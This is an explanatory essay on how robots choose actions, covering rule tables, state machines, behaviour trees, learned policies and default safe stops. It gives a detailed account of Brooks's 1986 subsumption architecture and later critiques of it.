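# Rule-based and learned decision-making in robots, and the safe stop as a default

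## How a robot gets from a situation to an action

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in them under the control of a program. That program must include a policy, which is a rule or function that takes what the robot senses and returns an action. Engineers can write the policy by hand as a set of rules, or train it by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match recorded examples or earn a high score. A policy trained this way is called a learned policy.

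Both kinds of policy encounter situations that their makers did not foresee, and a common response is to have the robot stop. A stationary robot rarely hits anything, but whether it is safe depends on the robot and where it stops.

Hospital delivery robots carry material between departments, laboratories, pharmacies and stores. According to *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), staff may still have to load them, resolve access problems and recover failed missions. Suppose one of these robots is taking blood samples down a corridor, and a grey heap about half a metre across lies on the floor ahead. The camera software cannot identify the heap, which could be a dropped blanket or a child crouching under one.

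### Sense, plan, act

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers divided a robot's controller into three parts, which Gat describes in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. A sensing system turns raw readings into a model of the world, a planner uses the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carries out the plan.

The early example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Its world model was a list of logical statements, such as that a certain door was open, and its planner searched for a sequence of actions that would make the goal statement true. We can work out roughly what Shakey would have done about the heap from the technical reports that Nilsson collected in *Shakey the Robot* (1984). When the robot was crossing a room it had not explored, a vision routine examined the image of the path ahead and returned CLEAR, UNKNOWN,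 or BLOCKED with a rough position. If the result was BLOCKED, another routine located the obstacle and entered it in the model. The route planner treated every object as a circle and looked for a way around it along the tangents. None of these steps required identifying the object. Shakey also had a reflex, below the level of planning, that stopped it from moving while any of its seven touch whiskers was in contact with something, unless a program overrode the reflex.

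Gat names two weaknesses of the approach. First, planning takes time, and the world can change before the robot finishes. If the heap is a child, the child may get up and walk while the robot is still computing a route. Second, when one step of a plan has an unexpected outcome, the robot carries out the later steps in a situation they do not fit. Gat calls the usual symptom "running researcher syndrome", in which researchers have to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

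Shakey's builders addressed the second problem with a top-level program that monitored each plan as it ran, detected when something had gone wrong and replanned from there (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017, *Shakey*). They also kept the robot's world simple, with half a dozen rooms, large painted blocks and floor tiles without visible markings. *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone*, in IEEE Spectrum, describes a robot at the award event that still navigated with A*, the shortest-path algorithm that Shakey's team invented.

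### Rules written by hand

A reactive controller skips the model and the plan and ties each kind of situation directly to an action. For the delivery robot it might look like this:

| Row | Condition | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person is less than 1 metre ahead | Stop |
| 2 | A person is 1 to 3 metres ahead | Slow to half speed |
| 3 | A cart, bed or bin is within 3 metres, with room to pass | Steer round it |
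| 4 | A cart, bed or bin is within 3 metres, with no room to pass | Stop and call staff |
| 5 | Nothing is within 3 metres | Drive at full speed |

Many times a second, the program reads the table from the top and carries out the action in the first row whose condition is true.

A single object can be under 1 metre away or between 1 and 3 metres away. It can be a person, a familiar object (a cart, bed or bin) or something else, and the robot may or may not have room to pass. That makes twelve situations, plus the empty corridor. The table covers nine of these thirteen and omits the four in which the object is neither a person nor familiar. The heap is one of these four. The conditions in rows 1 to 4 are false because the software cannot classify the heap, and the condition in row 5 is false because the laser scanner detects an object.

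The robot's next action depends on details outside the table. The motors may keep their last command and drive the robot into the heap at full speed, or they may receive no command and halt. Engineers can remove this uncertainty by adding a sixth row whose condition is always true and whose action is to stop. This row is the simplest form of a default safe stop.

The always-true row can also hold an action other than a stop. Shakey used tables of the same kind for its mid-level actions. The five-row table for going through a door, which Kuipers and colleagues reproduce, ends with the condition "true", and the action beside it is to drive to a point near the door. According to Nilsson's collection, if a table had no such row and no condition was true, control went back to the routine that had called the table, which then had to check whether the job was done. Each row could run only three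 times by default, because otherwise the robot could have repeated a useless action forever. If a row came up true a fourth time, control also went back to the calling routine.

A table that covers every situation can still give the wrong action. With a person 2 metres ahead and the heap at half a metre, row 2 is the first row whose condition is true, so the robot drives into the heap at half speed. When several rules apply at once, the robot needs a way to choose between them. The subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks introduced in 1986, does this by stacking the rules in layers.

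### State machines and behaviour trees

A finite state machine keeps track of what the robot is in the middle of doing, which a plain rule table does not. The robot is always in one state, such as Driving, Passing or Waiting. Each state runs its own controller, and events trigger transitions between states. If nobody has written a transition out of Driving for "unidentified object", the machine usually stays in Driving, and the robot carries on towards the heap. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) describe a remedy in which every state has a failure transition to a common selector state, which checks the robot and its surroundings and chooses the next state.

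Behaviour trees came to robotics from computer games. At every tick of a clock, the program runs through the tree from the root, and each node returns Success, Failure or Running. A Sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, and a Fallback node runs them until one succeeds. The delivery robot's tree could be a Fallback node with three branches: drive if the path is clear; steer round if the obstacle is familiar and there is room; stop and call staff. At the heap, the first two branches return Failure and the robot stops. When somebody picks the heap up, the first branch works again at the next tick and the robot drives on. The programmer doesn't have to write a transition back to driving. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) gives a similar example, in which a robot drops a ball while placing it and goes back to picking it up or looking for it.

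The choice between a behaviour tree and a state machine may make little difference to what the robot does. Iovino and colleagues gave a mobile robot with an arm the same task in both formats, in simulation and on a real machine, and found that its behaviour did not depend on the format. The formats do differ in how much work they take to maintain. Adding a behaviour to a tree takes a constant amount of work, while in a fault-tolerant state machine the work grows with the number of states and transitions. Industry still preferred state machines when Iovino and colleagues wrote, but *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) notes that behaviour trees run navigation and recovery in Nav2, the navigation software of the widely used ROS 2 framework. In either format, an engineer has to think of the last branch, which the robot takes when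 no other applies.

### A trained policy

In imitation learning, people drive the robot while it records camera images and their commands. A training program then adjusts a network until it reproduces the person's command for each image. Small copying errors can grow during a drive. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward, such as plus one for a delivery and minus one for a collision. Training makes the rewarded actions more likely.

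Neither method yields a table that someone could check for gaps. Shakey's camera delivered pictures of 120 by 120 points with 32 levels of grey, which already allows $32^{14400}$ different images, against the thirteen situations above. There is also no row that can come out false. A network is a long calculation, so any image that goes in makes numbers come out, here perhaps a speed and a steering angle. Where the network picks from a list of actions instead, it commonly computes a score $z_i$ for each and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

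$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to one. Suppose the network's scores for the heap are 0.2 for driving on, 0.1 for steering round it and 0 for stopping. These become probabilities of about 37, 33 and 30 per cent, so a robot that takes the most likely action drives on. Stopping was an option, but the network selects it only if training happened to link images like this one to stopping.

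A robot could stop whenever its highest probability is low, as it is at 37 per cent, but this rule can fail because classification networks are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs, as *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes. The heap might instead produce scores of 6, 1 and 0, which give driving on a probability of 99 per cent.

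A learned policy can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations it meets and those in its training data. Sinha and colleagues write the probability distribution of the training examples as $P_{\text{train}}$ and that of later examples as $P_{\text{test}}$, and a shift means that the two differ. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when a drone flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Sometimes the right answer for a given input changes, as when worn motors respond differently to the same command. A network can also fail without a shift, on inputs that were always possible but rare in the training data, which probably include a heap on a hospital floor.

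In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot motions. They used tasks from LIBERO, a simulated test for robot arms on which such models succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. In one task, the arm had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers swapped the bottle for alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm made the grasping motion in empty air. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", it still picked up the dressing. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports similar results for changed instructions. A model told to fetch the butter still fetched the soup it had trained on. Newer models do better under disturbance. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports 78.4 per cent success for its model on the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus,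 without further training, still well below its 97.5 per cent on the standard ones.

A network can decline a task only if its designers give it a way to do so. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives language models a special output for abstaining, which ends the text and triggers a fallback, such as a refusal. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) has a question-answering robot first output either "answer" or "abstain".

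A model that can decline an instruction may still not do so. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested models that write action plans for robots and could decline in plain words. They used 6,069 instructions that a robot ought not to carry out as given, such as a request to hand over a rubber duck when there is none in the scene. The best model declined 39.0 per cent of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots, declined 16.5 per cent. With better prompting, the Google model declined 93.6 per cent. However, every instruction in the benchmark calls for declining, so a model that declined everything would score 100 per cent.

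### Four kinds of ambiguity

The robot cannot classify the heap. Other problems can leave a robot without a clear choice, and they need different remedies.

Sensors can give conflicting readings. A laser scanner may report an obstacle at 2 metres while the camera shows bare floor, and the robot cannot tell from the current readings which is wrong. Gat gives the example of ultrasonic sensors. A surface can reflect sound like a mirror, so the reading shows open space and a purely reactive robot may drive into the obstacle. A record that a wall was there a moment ago would help, which is an argument for keeping some model of the world. Always trusting the sensor that reports danger also prevents the collision, but it causes false stops, which are stops when there is no danger.

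Goals can conflict even when the sensors are right. For example, the samples may be urgent when the only way past an obstacle runs closer to it than the robot's safety distance allows. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) reports a small case of this on a real robot controlled by a behaviour tree. The robot had to go round an obstacle and then through a door that a person was holding open. It got round the obstacle in all ten trials, but in one the safety margin that its map draws around objects extended across the doorway, and the planner found no path through the open door.

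An object that fits no category is a problem mainly when the robot's action depends on the category. Shakey treated obstacles as circles and went around them, so it didn't need to know what they were. But the category matters when it determines how much distance the robot should keep, since half a metre is plenty for a blanket and too little for a child.

The last case is that no rule applies. In the five-row table, this happens when the object is unclassified, but either can easily occur without the other. With the sixth row added, a rule covers the heap even though it is still unidentified. Conversely, the camera software might identify a guide dog correctly and with near certainty, but the table has no row for dogs. Better cameras won't help with the dog, because the gap is in the policy. With a learned policy, this kind of ambiguity is never visible, because the network always returns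 an output.

### When stopping is safe

Stopping is a reasonable response only if the stopped robot is safe. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a machine can remain without unacceptable risk. When something fails, a fail-safe machine enters a safe state, while a fail-operational machine keeps working, perhaps with reduced ability.

A lift is fail-safe. Springs press its brake shut and electric power holds the brake open, so a power cut stops the car. The passengers have to wait, but their situation gets no worse unless there is a fire. Machine builders sort stops into categories by whether and when the power goes off. An aircraft, by contrast, cannot stop safely in flight. It has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, which may be hours away. Its designers therefore duplicate engines and flight computers so that it can still land after one of them fails.

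Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot, as it is for a lift, but *Policy Library CBF* (2026) gives a case where it isn't, with Toyota's hospital robot Potaro as the motivation. In its test scenarios, two or three stretchers come down a narrow corridor at 3 metres a second and take up the usable width. If the robot stops, it stays in their path, though the same stop would be harmless in a wide lobby. If it backs away along the corridor, the faster stretchers catch up with it. The robot can get clear by turning into a side room, waiting until they have passed and then resuming its trip. That requires working sensors, motors and software, which a fault may have disabled.

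Even a harmless stop leaves someone with a problem. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) describes trials in which a robot guiding blind people got stuck several times at a slanted wall, which its sensors detected too late. Its software kept announcing an obstacle. The participants had to call for help and explain what had happened before actors playing passers-by moved the robot by hand. Several said afterwards that they would be uncomfortable asking strangers to do this, especially given the robot's weight.

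### Which part decides what

Most working robots combine these designs. Shakey already had three levels, with a planner above rule tables and reflexes below them. The three-layer arrangement that Gat calls a de facto standard has fast feedback loops at the bottom, a slow planner at the top and a sequencer in between that selects which loop runs. Learning can be used in any of these layers. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone whose learned components recognise objects and predict their movements for separate planning and control modules. They contrast it with a household arm in which a single network turns camera images into motion.

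The hospital robot would probably resemble the drone, with a trained network labelling what the camera sees and a hand-written table choosing the manoeuvre. If the network labels the heap "unknown", row 6 stops the robot. If it labels the heap "cart" with 99 per cent confidence, row 3 steers the robot round it at a distance that suits carts. If it returns no object, and the heap lies too low for the laser scanner to detect, row 5 sends the robot ahead at full speed. An engineer can check all six rows and find nothing missing, but the network's output determines which row applies in each case.

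Knowing which part of a robot makes each decision, and whether that part signals when it fails, is more useful than knowing whether the robot is rule-based or learned. Gat wanted low-level routines to "fail cognizantly", meaning they should detect their own failures so that another part of the system can correct them. A rule table can do this when no rule matches the situation, but a network that wrongly labels a child "cart" with 99 per cent confidence gives the rest of the system no sign of the error.

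## Brooks's mobile robot of 1986: layered rules and how they settle conflicts

A program that reads a table of rules from the top and acts on the first one that applies can respond to a person 2 metres away without checking for a heap at half a metre. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a program that instead has layers of rules, all running continuously. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, while the lower layer keeps working. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture because the higher layer subsumes the lower layer's role.

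Brooks listed eight levels of competence for a mobile robot. At level 0 it avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it also wanders about, and at level 2 it picks out distant places and heads for them. Level 3 adds maps and routes, and at level 7 the robot would reason about how objects behave. By 1986 he had built only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2. His method was to build level 0 and debug it thoroughly, then add each higher level without changing the ones below. The robot could therefore move as soon as level 0 worked, whereas a sense-plan-act robot needs all its parts before it can do anything.

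The robot, which Brooks later called Allen, was a cylinder about 43 centimetres across and 76 centimetres high. It had two cameras and a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing the echo of a sound pulse. A separate machine did most of the computing and exchanged data with the robot by radio.

Each layer consists of modules, and each module is a small finite state machine that can store a few values. Modules send each other messages along "wires", which on this robot were software connections. An input holds only the latest message and no module confirms receipt, so messages often get lost. The modules share no memory, and no module in a layer is in charge of the others.

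### Level 0: keep clear of everything

Level 0 has six modules. The Sonar module collects the twelve distance readings, discards invalid ones and turns the rest into a map of each obstacle's direction and distance. The Feelforce and Collide modules both read this map.

Feelforce treats every obstacle as if it pushed the robot away, and adds up the pushes. Each push falls with the square of the distance, so the total can be written as

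$$\mathbf{F} = -\sum_i \frac{k}{d_i^2}\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to obstacle $i$, $\mathbf{u}_i$ is an arrow of length one that points from the robot towards it, and $k$ sets the overall strength. An object at 1 metre pushes four times as hard as the same object at 2 metres. The exact formula does not matter much. Brooks had printed the complete program in an earlier MIT memo with the same title, *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), and there the push fell with the fifth power of the distance, which makes the ratio 32. By 1986 he could report that level 0 worked with a wide range of force functions and with very coarsely calibrated sonars.

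If $\mathbf{F}$ is longer than a threshold, Runaway sends the Turn module an angle and a distance that take the robot away from the obstacles. Turn rotates the robot on the spot and passes the rest of the command to Forward, which drives the robot. Turn ignores further commands until Forward has finished.

Collide checks the map for an object directly ahead and sends Forward a halt signal if it finds one. It does this whether or not the robot is moving, but the signal has no effect on a stationary robot.

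This halt only cuts short the current motion, unlike the safe stop at the bottom of a rule table, and no module in level 0 holds the robot in place afterward. Once the robot is still, Turn accepts commands again, and if the object's push is above the threshold, Runaway's next command drives the robot away. Brooks combined fleeing and halting so that the robot could get away from a moving obstacle, perhaps in many short moves, without running into a stationary one.

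With only level 0 running, the robot found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. Fleeing has an advantage over stopping when the approaching object will not stop, but the robot ends up wherever the approaching objects push it.

### Level 1: wander, and add the forces

Level 1 adds two modules. Wander produces a random heading about every ten seconds. Avoid treats that heading as another force, $\mathbf{H}$, and adds it to the push from the obstacles:

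$$\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{H} + \mathbf{F}$$

The robot then moves in the direction of $\mathbf{R}$. Suppose $\mathbf{H}$ has length 1 and points straight ahead, and a person stands 30 degrees to the left. If the person's push has length 0.5, $\mathbf{R}$ points about 24 degrees to the right. If the person comes closer, from 1.4 metres to 1 metre, the push doubles and $\mathbf{R}$ points 75 degrees to the right. The robot needs no rule for "person on the left", and its detour gets wider as the person gets closer. Avoid sends a command only if $\mathbf{R}$ is long enough, and it drops any motion that would take less than a second.

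Avoid and Runaway now send different commands to Turn. Runaway's command leads directly away from the obstacles, while Avoid's is a compromise between moving away from them and following the heading. The robot needs a way to choose between the two commands.

### Suppression and inhibition

Brooks provided two ways for one module to override another. In suppression, a message on an extra wire replaces a module's usual input, which stays blocked for a set time. In inhibition, a message on an extra wire blocks a module's output for a set time without replacing it. The blocked messages are lost, and the module that sent them keeps running as before.

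One line of the program gives Avoid priority over Runaway:

`(defwire 1 (avoid command) ((suppress (turn command) 20.0)))`

When Avoid sends a command to Turn, it blocks Runaway's commands to Turn for the next 20 seconds. The robot still takes obstacles into account, because Avoid has already included their push in its own sum.

The length of the block determines how often Runaway can act. Avoid computes $\mathbf{R}$ once for each new heading, so between headings only Runaway can respond to somebody who walks up to a stationary robot. With a heading every ten seconds and a block of 20, Runaway would almost always be blocked. In the 1985 program the same override lasts 1.5 seconds, which leaves Runaway free for most of the interval. Brooks reports that the real robot tended to overshoot under level 1 and that Runaway then reacted, which fits the shorter setting better.

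The 1985 program shows how many such overrides even a small robot needs:

| Sending module | What it blocks | What gets through instead | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid (level 1) | Runaway's command | Avoid's command | 1.5 s |
| Pathplan (level 2) | Wander's heading | Pathplan's heading | 15 s |
| Grabber (level 2) | Wander's heading | Nothing | 2 s |
| Grabber (level 2) | Avoid's command | Nothing | 0.25 s |
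| Grabber (level 2) | Runaway's command | Nothing | 2 s |
| Grabber (level 2) | Collide's halt signal | Grabber's own halt signal | 0.5 s |
| Straighten (level 2) | Other modules' motor commands | Straighten's command | 1.5 s |
| Straighten (level 2) | Collide's halt signal | Nothing | 2.5 s |

Grabber stopped the robot and cleared the wires before a new trip. Brooks acknowledged that for about two seconds the robot then could not dodge approaching objects. Straighten turned the robot on the spot at the end of a trip and blocked the halt signal, because Collide might otherwise react to an object the robot was only rotating past. Brooks reasoned that a robot turning in place cannot drive into anything, though something could still approach it.

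A higher layer can switch off level 0's reflexes even if nobody changes level 0's code. Neither Grabber nor Straighten appears among the modules that Brooks described in 1986, and he later wrote that Allen's halt reflex kept operating unchanged under the higher layers. That was a choice in how Allen was wired, and the architecture would still allow a new layer to block the halt.

### Level 2: head for a distant place

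Level 2 looks for a corridor of free space and drives along it. Its Status module reports whether the robot is busy and, after each move, how far the wheels have turned. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook blocks Wander and starts a search. Look passes a suitable corridor to Pathplan as an angle and a distance. Integrate adds up the robot's movements, and Pathplan uses the total to work out how much of the trip is left. The Stereo module was supposed to find corridors with the cameras, but it was not ready, so Brooks used a sonar-based corridor finder instead.

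Pathplan cannot command the motors, so it sends a heading to Avoid. There, this heading suppresses the one from Wander, and Avoid adds the push from the obstacles as before. The robot may therefore move in a different direction from the one Pathplan sent, so Pathplan needs the reports from the wheels.

Suppose now that somebody steps in front of the robot during such a trip. The wiring, with the timings of the 1985 program, gives this sequence:

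1. The robot has been standing idle. Whenlook starts a search, the corridor finder returns a direction and a distance of 8 metres, and Pathplan sends a heading to Avoid.
2. Avoid adds the push from the walls and sends a command to Turn, which shuts Runaway out. The robot turns and drives off.
3. A person steps out directly ahead. Avoid cannot steer the robot round them yet, because Turn ignores commands until the current motion ends. Sonar updates its map once a second, so up to a second passes before Collide detects the person and sends a halt. Forward stops the robot.
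4. The wheels' report reaches Pathplan, which calculates that the goal is still ahead and sends a new heading. If the person stands slightly to the left, $\mathbf{R}$ points to the right and the robot goes round them.
5. If the person stands exactly in line with the goal, the push and the heading point in opposite directions and may nearly cancel. Avoid then sends nothing. Pathplan sends a new heading only after a report of movement, so it sends nothing either.
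6. At most 1.5 seconds after Avoid's last command, the override runs out and Runaway's commands reach Turn again. If the person is close enough, the robot moves away from them. This movement produces a new report from the wheels, and Pathplan sends another heading from the new position.
7. If the person's push is too weak to trigger Runaway, the robot stands still. A few seconds later Whenlook detects that it is idle and starts a new search.

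In step 6 the lower layer takes over because the higher layer has stopped sending messages and its override has expired. No module had to detect a failure, so the same would happen if the higher layer had crashed. Brooks counted this as a source of robustness, since a higher layer can displace a lower one only by sending something in its place.

The lower layer takes over again when the timer on the higher layer's override runs out, and Brooks made these timers much shorter in a later version. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) explains that a higher layer then had to keep sending messages to stay in control, because each override lasted only two ticks of a clock. On most of the robots the clock ticked every 0.04 seconds, so the lower layer regained control less than a tenth of a second after the messages stopped.

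### Which conflicts the layers settle

When two commands are incompatible, the wiring determines which takes priority. Pathplan's heading replaces Wander's, Avoid's command replaces Runaway's, and a halt from Collide ends a forward motion. The engineer fixes these priorities in advance, and the program never compares how urgent the commands are. Brooks gave an example in which urgency changes: a robot inspecting railway tracks should ignore the last ten ties once it hears a train. In a subsumption robot, the reflex to get out of the way sits in the lowest layer, which higher layers can override. The robot's escape then depends on whether the higher layer has taken the danger into account, as Avoid does by adding $\mathbf{F}$.

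Adding forces resolves a conflict only when a compromise works, such as when the goal is straight ahead and a person is to one side. If a robot can pass a post on the left or the right, averaging the two directions steers it into the post.

The robot does not sort objects into categories, so an object that fits none causes no conflict. The robot would keep the same distance from a blanket as from a crouching child of the same size.

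The design does not settle conflicts between sensor readings. Brooks argued that a layered robot can partly avoid the problem, because each layer can use whichever sensors suit it without merging them into one picture. But Allen's levels 0 to 2 all relied on the same ring of sonars to detect their surroundings. If an obstacle returns no echo, it is missing from the map that both Feelforce and Collide use, so the robot neither moves away nor halts. Brooks planned to add feelers for objects at ground level, which suggests that the sonars could miss low objects, such as a heap on the floor. In 1990 he still listed the cases that require combining sensors among the problems to solve.

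If no module sends a command, the robot stands still. This is therefore the default here too, but nobody wrote it as a rule, and it can happen by accident.

### The robot that stopped in front of a wall

Brooks reports such an accident. A faulty sonar reading sometimes made the robot choose a goal on the far side of a wall. The goal pulled it forward and the wall pushed it back. If the pull has a constant strength $H$ and we treat the wall as one obstacle straight ahead, the two are equal when

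$$\frac{k}{d^2} = H, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \sqrt{\frac{k}{H}}$$

The push is stronger when the robot is closer to the wall than this distance, and the pull is stronger when it is further away, so the robot settles near this distance. $\mathbf{R}$ is then too short for Avoid to send a command, and the robot, in Brooks's words, "sits still defeated by the obstacle".

The stop is harmless but unplanned, and Avoid and Pathplan both follow their rules exactly. Avoid discards a small force because it normally means there is nothing worth doing, and it cannot distinguish that case from two large forces that cancel. Whenlook, which has no information about walls or goals, gets the robot moving again. It detects that the robot has been idle for a few seconds and starts a search for another corridor.

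This remedy is simple, and it works even when nobody foresaw the cause, because it depends only on the robot being idle. However, none of the modules that Brooks describes records failed goals, so if the sonars make the same error again, the robot can choose the same goal again.

### How well the robot was tested

When Brooks wrote the memo in August 1985, the physical robot was not ready and he had tested the layers only in simulation. The simulator added errors of up to 5 per cent to every turn and forward move, let sonar beams bounce off several walls, and put noise into the readings. The simulated robot wandered without hitting anything. With level 2, it approximately reached two goals in a row and went round a square obstacle on the way.

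By 1986 the real robot had spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room without hitting any fixed or moving obstacle, though Brooks added that the moving ones had been "careful to move slowly". When people walked in front of it under level 2, it detoured and still reached its goal, even if it had to squeeze between obstacles.

These results show that the design worked, but they give little evidence of how safe it was. If "a few hours" means four, a robot that collided on average once every 80 minutes would still have had about a one in twenty chance of running that long without a collision. Brooks claimed no more than the results showed, and wrote that a fast enough object or a cluttered enough room might cause a collision.

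### Genghis and Herbert

Brooks's group built several more robots on the same principle. In *A Robot That Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, Brooks (1989) presented Genghis, a six-legged robot that walked over rough terrain and followed a person by their infrared radiation. It weighed about a kilogram and had twelve motors. The bottom layer made it stand up, and the next made it walk without using any sensors. Further layers adjusted the legs to rough ground and lifted them over obstacles, and another let the robot walk only when it detected a person. No module held a model of the whole body, or even of one leg. According to Brooks, each new ability was added without changing the existing network.

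Herbert had the more ambitious job of wandering through offices, finding empty soda cans on people's desks and taking them away. Jonathan Connell, who programmed it, described the system in *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989). Its 24 processors ran more than 40 behaviours, small control modules that each served one purpose. The behaviours sent each other no messages. Each one read sensors and issued commands, and a fixed network determined which commands reached the motors.

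Herbert's behaviours coordinated through their effects on the world. When the laser system found a can, it drove the robot until the arm was in line with the can, but it sent the arm no signal. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started to search when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a light beam between its fingers. This made Herbert good at taking advantage of luck. If somebody put a can into its hand, it grasped the can and pulled in its arm as though it had found the can itself.

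However, Herbert's wheels can be stationary because the robot has lined up with a can or because it has halted for some other reason, and the arm's behaviours get the same reading in both cases.

### What the critics objected to

Looking back in the 1990s, Gat credited subsumption with early success. Brooks's robots were already driving around the laboratory while robots that planned first were still computing. But Gat thought Herbert marked the limit of the approach. Its abilities were still impressive years later, and no later subsumption robot had matched it, but it was very unreliable. Gat knew of no record that it had ever retrieved a can from start to finish without a fault.

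Gat's explanation is that subsumption can combine simple modules into complex ones only by overriding the value on one wire with a value from another. Gat quotes Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had experimented with the architecture and found that this made the layers hard to separate. A higher layer interferes with the inner workings of the layer below, so its designer has to know those workings, and a small change at the bottom can force a redesign of everything above it. They rarely found it useful to let behaviours communicate through the world, as Herbert's did, because very similar situations could mean different things in different contexts. They also questioned the ranking of the layers: "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels."

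The objection to the ranking is the most serious one for a robot's stop, because Allen's halt and flight reflexes are in the lowest layer and the architecture's standard mechanism is for higher layers to override lower ones.

Gat compared Herbert with Tooth and Rocky III, two layered robots from 1989 and 1990. Their higher layers passed inputs or advice to the lower layers rather than replacing their output, and the lower layers took this into account when computing the command. Both robots searched for small objects and carried them back to a beacon, and they ran many dozens of trials without failing. Herbert had a harder task and a more complicated vision system, as Gat acknowledged, so this is weaker evidence against overriding than it looks. Allen already worked partly this way, with Pathplan sending Avoid a heading and Avoid determining how to use it.

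Brooks had replied to a general form of the complaint before Gat wrote. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he recalled people telling him after his talks that the robot would fail if they changed its surroundings in some particular way, that such systems must be almost impossible to debug, and that the method could not be extended to some task he had not mentioned. He answered that nobody blames a medical expert system for being unable to climb mountains, and that an elephant's intelligence deserves study even though it does not play chess. Supporters of symbolic reasoning were allowed to solve their problems one at a time, and he asked for the same patience. He also thought obscure test cases did harm, because handling them makes a robot more complicated and less robust overall.

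This is a fair reply to somebody who dismisses the approach because it cannot yet do everything. It does not address the narrower objection that overriding wires is a poor way to combine many behaviours. Brooks seems to have been aware of this difficulty, since the first item on his list of unsolved problems was how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together productively. Whether a designer can reasonably ignore rare cases depends on what happens when one occurs. A small laboratory robot that gets stuck is a nuisance, but a heavy or fast machine can hurt someone the first time it meets a case its designer left out.

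### A central switch

Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999), in *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*, found that subsumption has a good deal in common with animal brains. A rat or cat without its cerebral cortex still searches for food and fights or escapes when attacked, though clumsily. Similarly, Allen would still avoid objects if its upper layers failed.

Prescott and colleagues described the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, as a central switch. Many parts of the brain send the basal ganglia requests for control of the muscles. The basal ganglia normally hold the movement systems back with a constant inhibitory signal, which they lift only for the action with the strongest request. They suggested that robots with layered control could use a similar device. It would compare the strength of competing requests each time, whereas a subsumption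 wire always gives priority to the same module. It should also switch cleanly and continue the current action when a competing request is only slightly stronger, so that the robot does not flip back and forth.

They also argued that a central switch needs fewer connections. If each of $n$ behaviours can inhibit every other, the network needs $n(n-1)$ connections, while a central switch needs only $2n$, one to and one from each behaviour. For the 15 behaviours that drove Herbert's arm, the totals would be 210 and 30. The comparison does not apply directly to subsumption, where overrides run in one direction and only between modules that conflict, but it does suggest why the wiring gets harder to design as layers are added.

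Prescott and colleagues based their proposal on anatomy, animal experiments and a computer model of the basal ganglia, and offered it as a suggestion for robot designers. The animal experiments also show how such a switch can fail. In rats with one kind of brain damage, the inhibition stays on permanently. The animals make no spontaneous movements for about a day, although they later recover much of their ability to walk and eat. When experimenters block the inhibition in part of the system, a rat cannot stop itself turning towards anything that touches its whiskers. A robot with a central switch might therefore freeze or react to every stimulus, depending on how the switch breaks. In Allen, if a higher layer stops sending signals, the basic reflexes still control the robot.

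### Three layers instead of many

Around 1991 three groups, working more or less independently, developed designs with a fast controller, a sequencer and a slow planner. These broke only partly with Brooks's approach. Connell, who had programmed Herbert, based his sequencer on subsumption. Gat explains the division by what each part has to store. The controller reacts to current readings and stores almost nothing, the sequencer keeps track of what has happened so far, and the planner makes predictions. Higher parts mostly choose which behaviour runs and with what settings, so they have less need to interfere with its signals.

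Gat's example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot with a ring of twelve sonars like Allen's. It competed in a robot contest in 1993, where it came second in one event and was the only robot to complete the other. Its controller constantly ran this set of rules, in which the first true condition decides:

| Condition | Action |
| --- | --- |
| The robot has hit something while driving forwards | Back up slowly for a few seconds |
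| The robot has hit something while driving backwards | Stop for a few seconds |
| An obstacle is close in front | Stop |
| An obstacle is further off in front | Slow down |
| None of these | Speed up gradually, to a maximum |

The last row applies whenever the sonars detect nothing, including when they miss an obstacle. To limit the effect of such misses, Gat made the robot slow down at once after a single reading that showed an obstacle but speed up again only after a series of clear readings, so one missed echo made little difference. While following a wall, Alfred also tracked how far it had driven without a valid reading of the wall, and it stopped after 2 metres.

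When an obstacle was directly ahead of Alfred, the controller had no information that favoured either side, so it left the choice to the sequencer. The sequencer turned the robot one way and then the other, through larger and larger angles, until it could drive forward some distance. Alfred's program thus had a specific procedure for the lack of a clear direction, whereas Allen, in front of its wall, had to wait for Whenlook to detect that it was idle and then look for a different goal.

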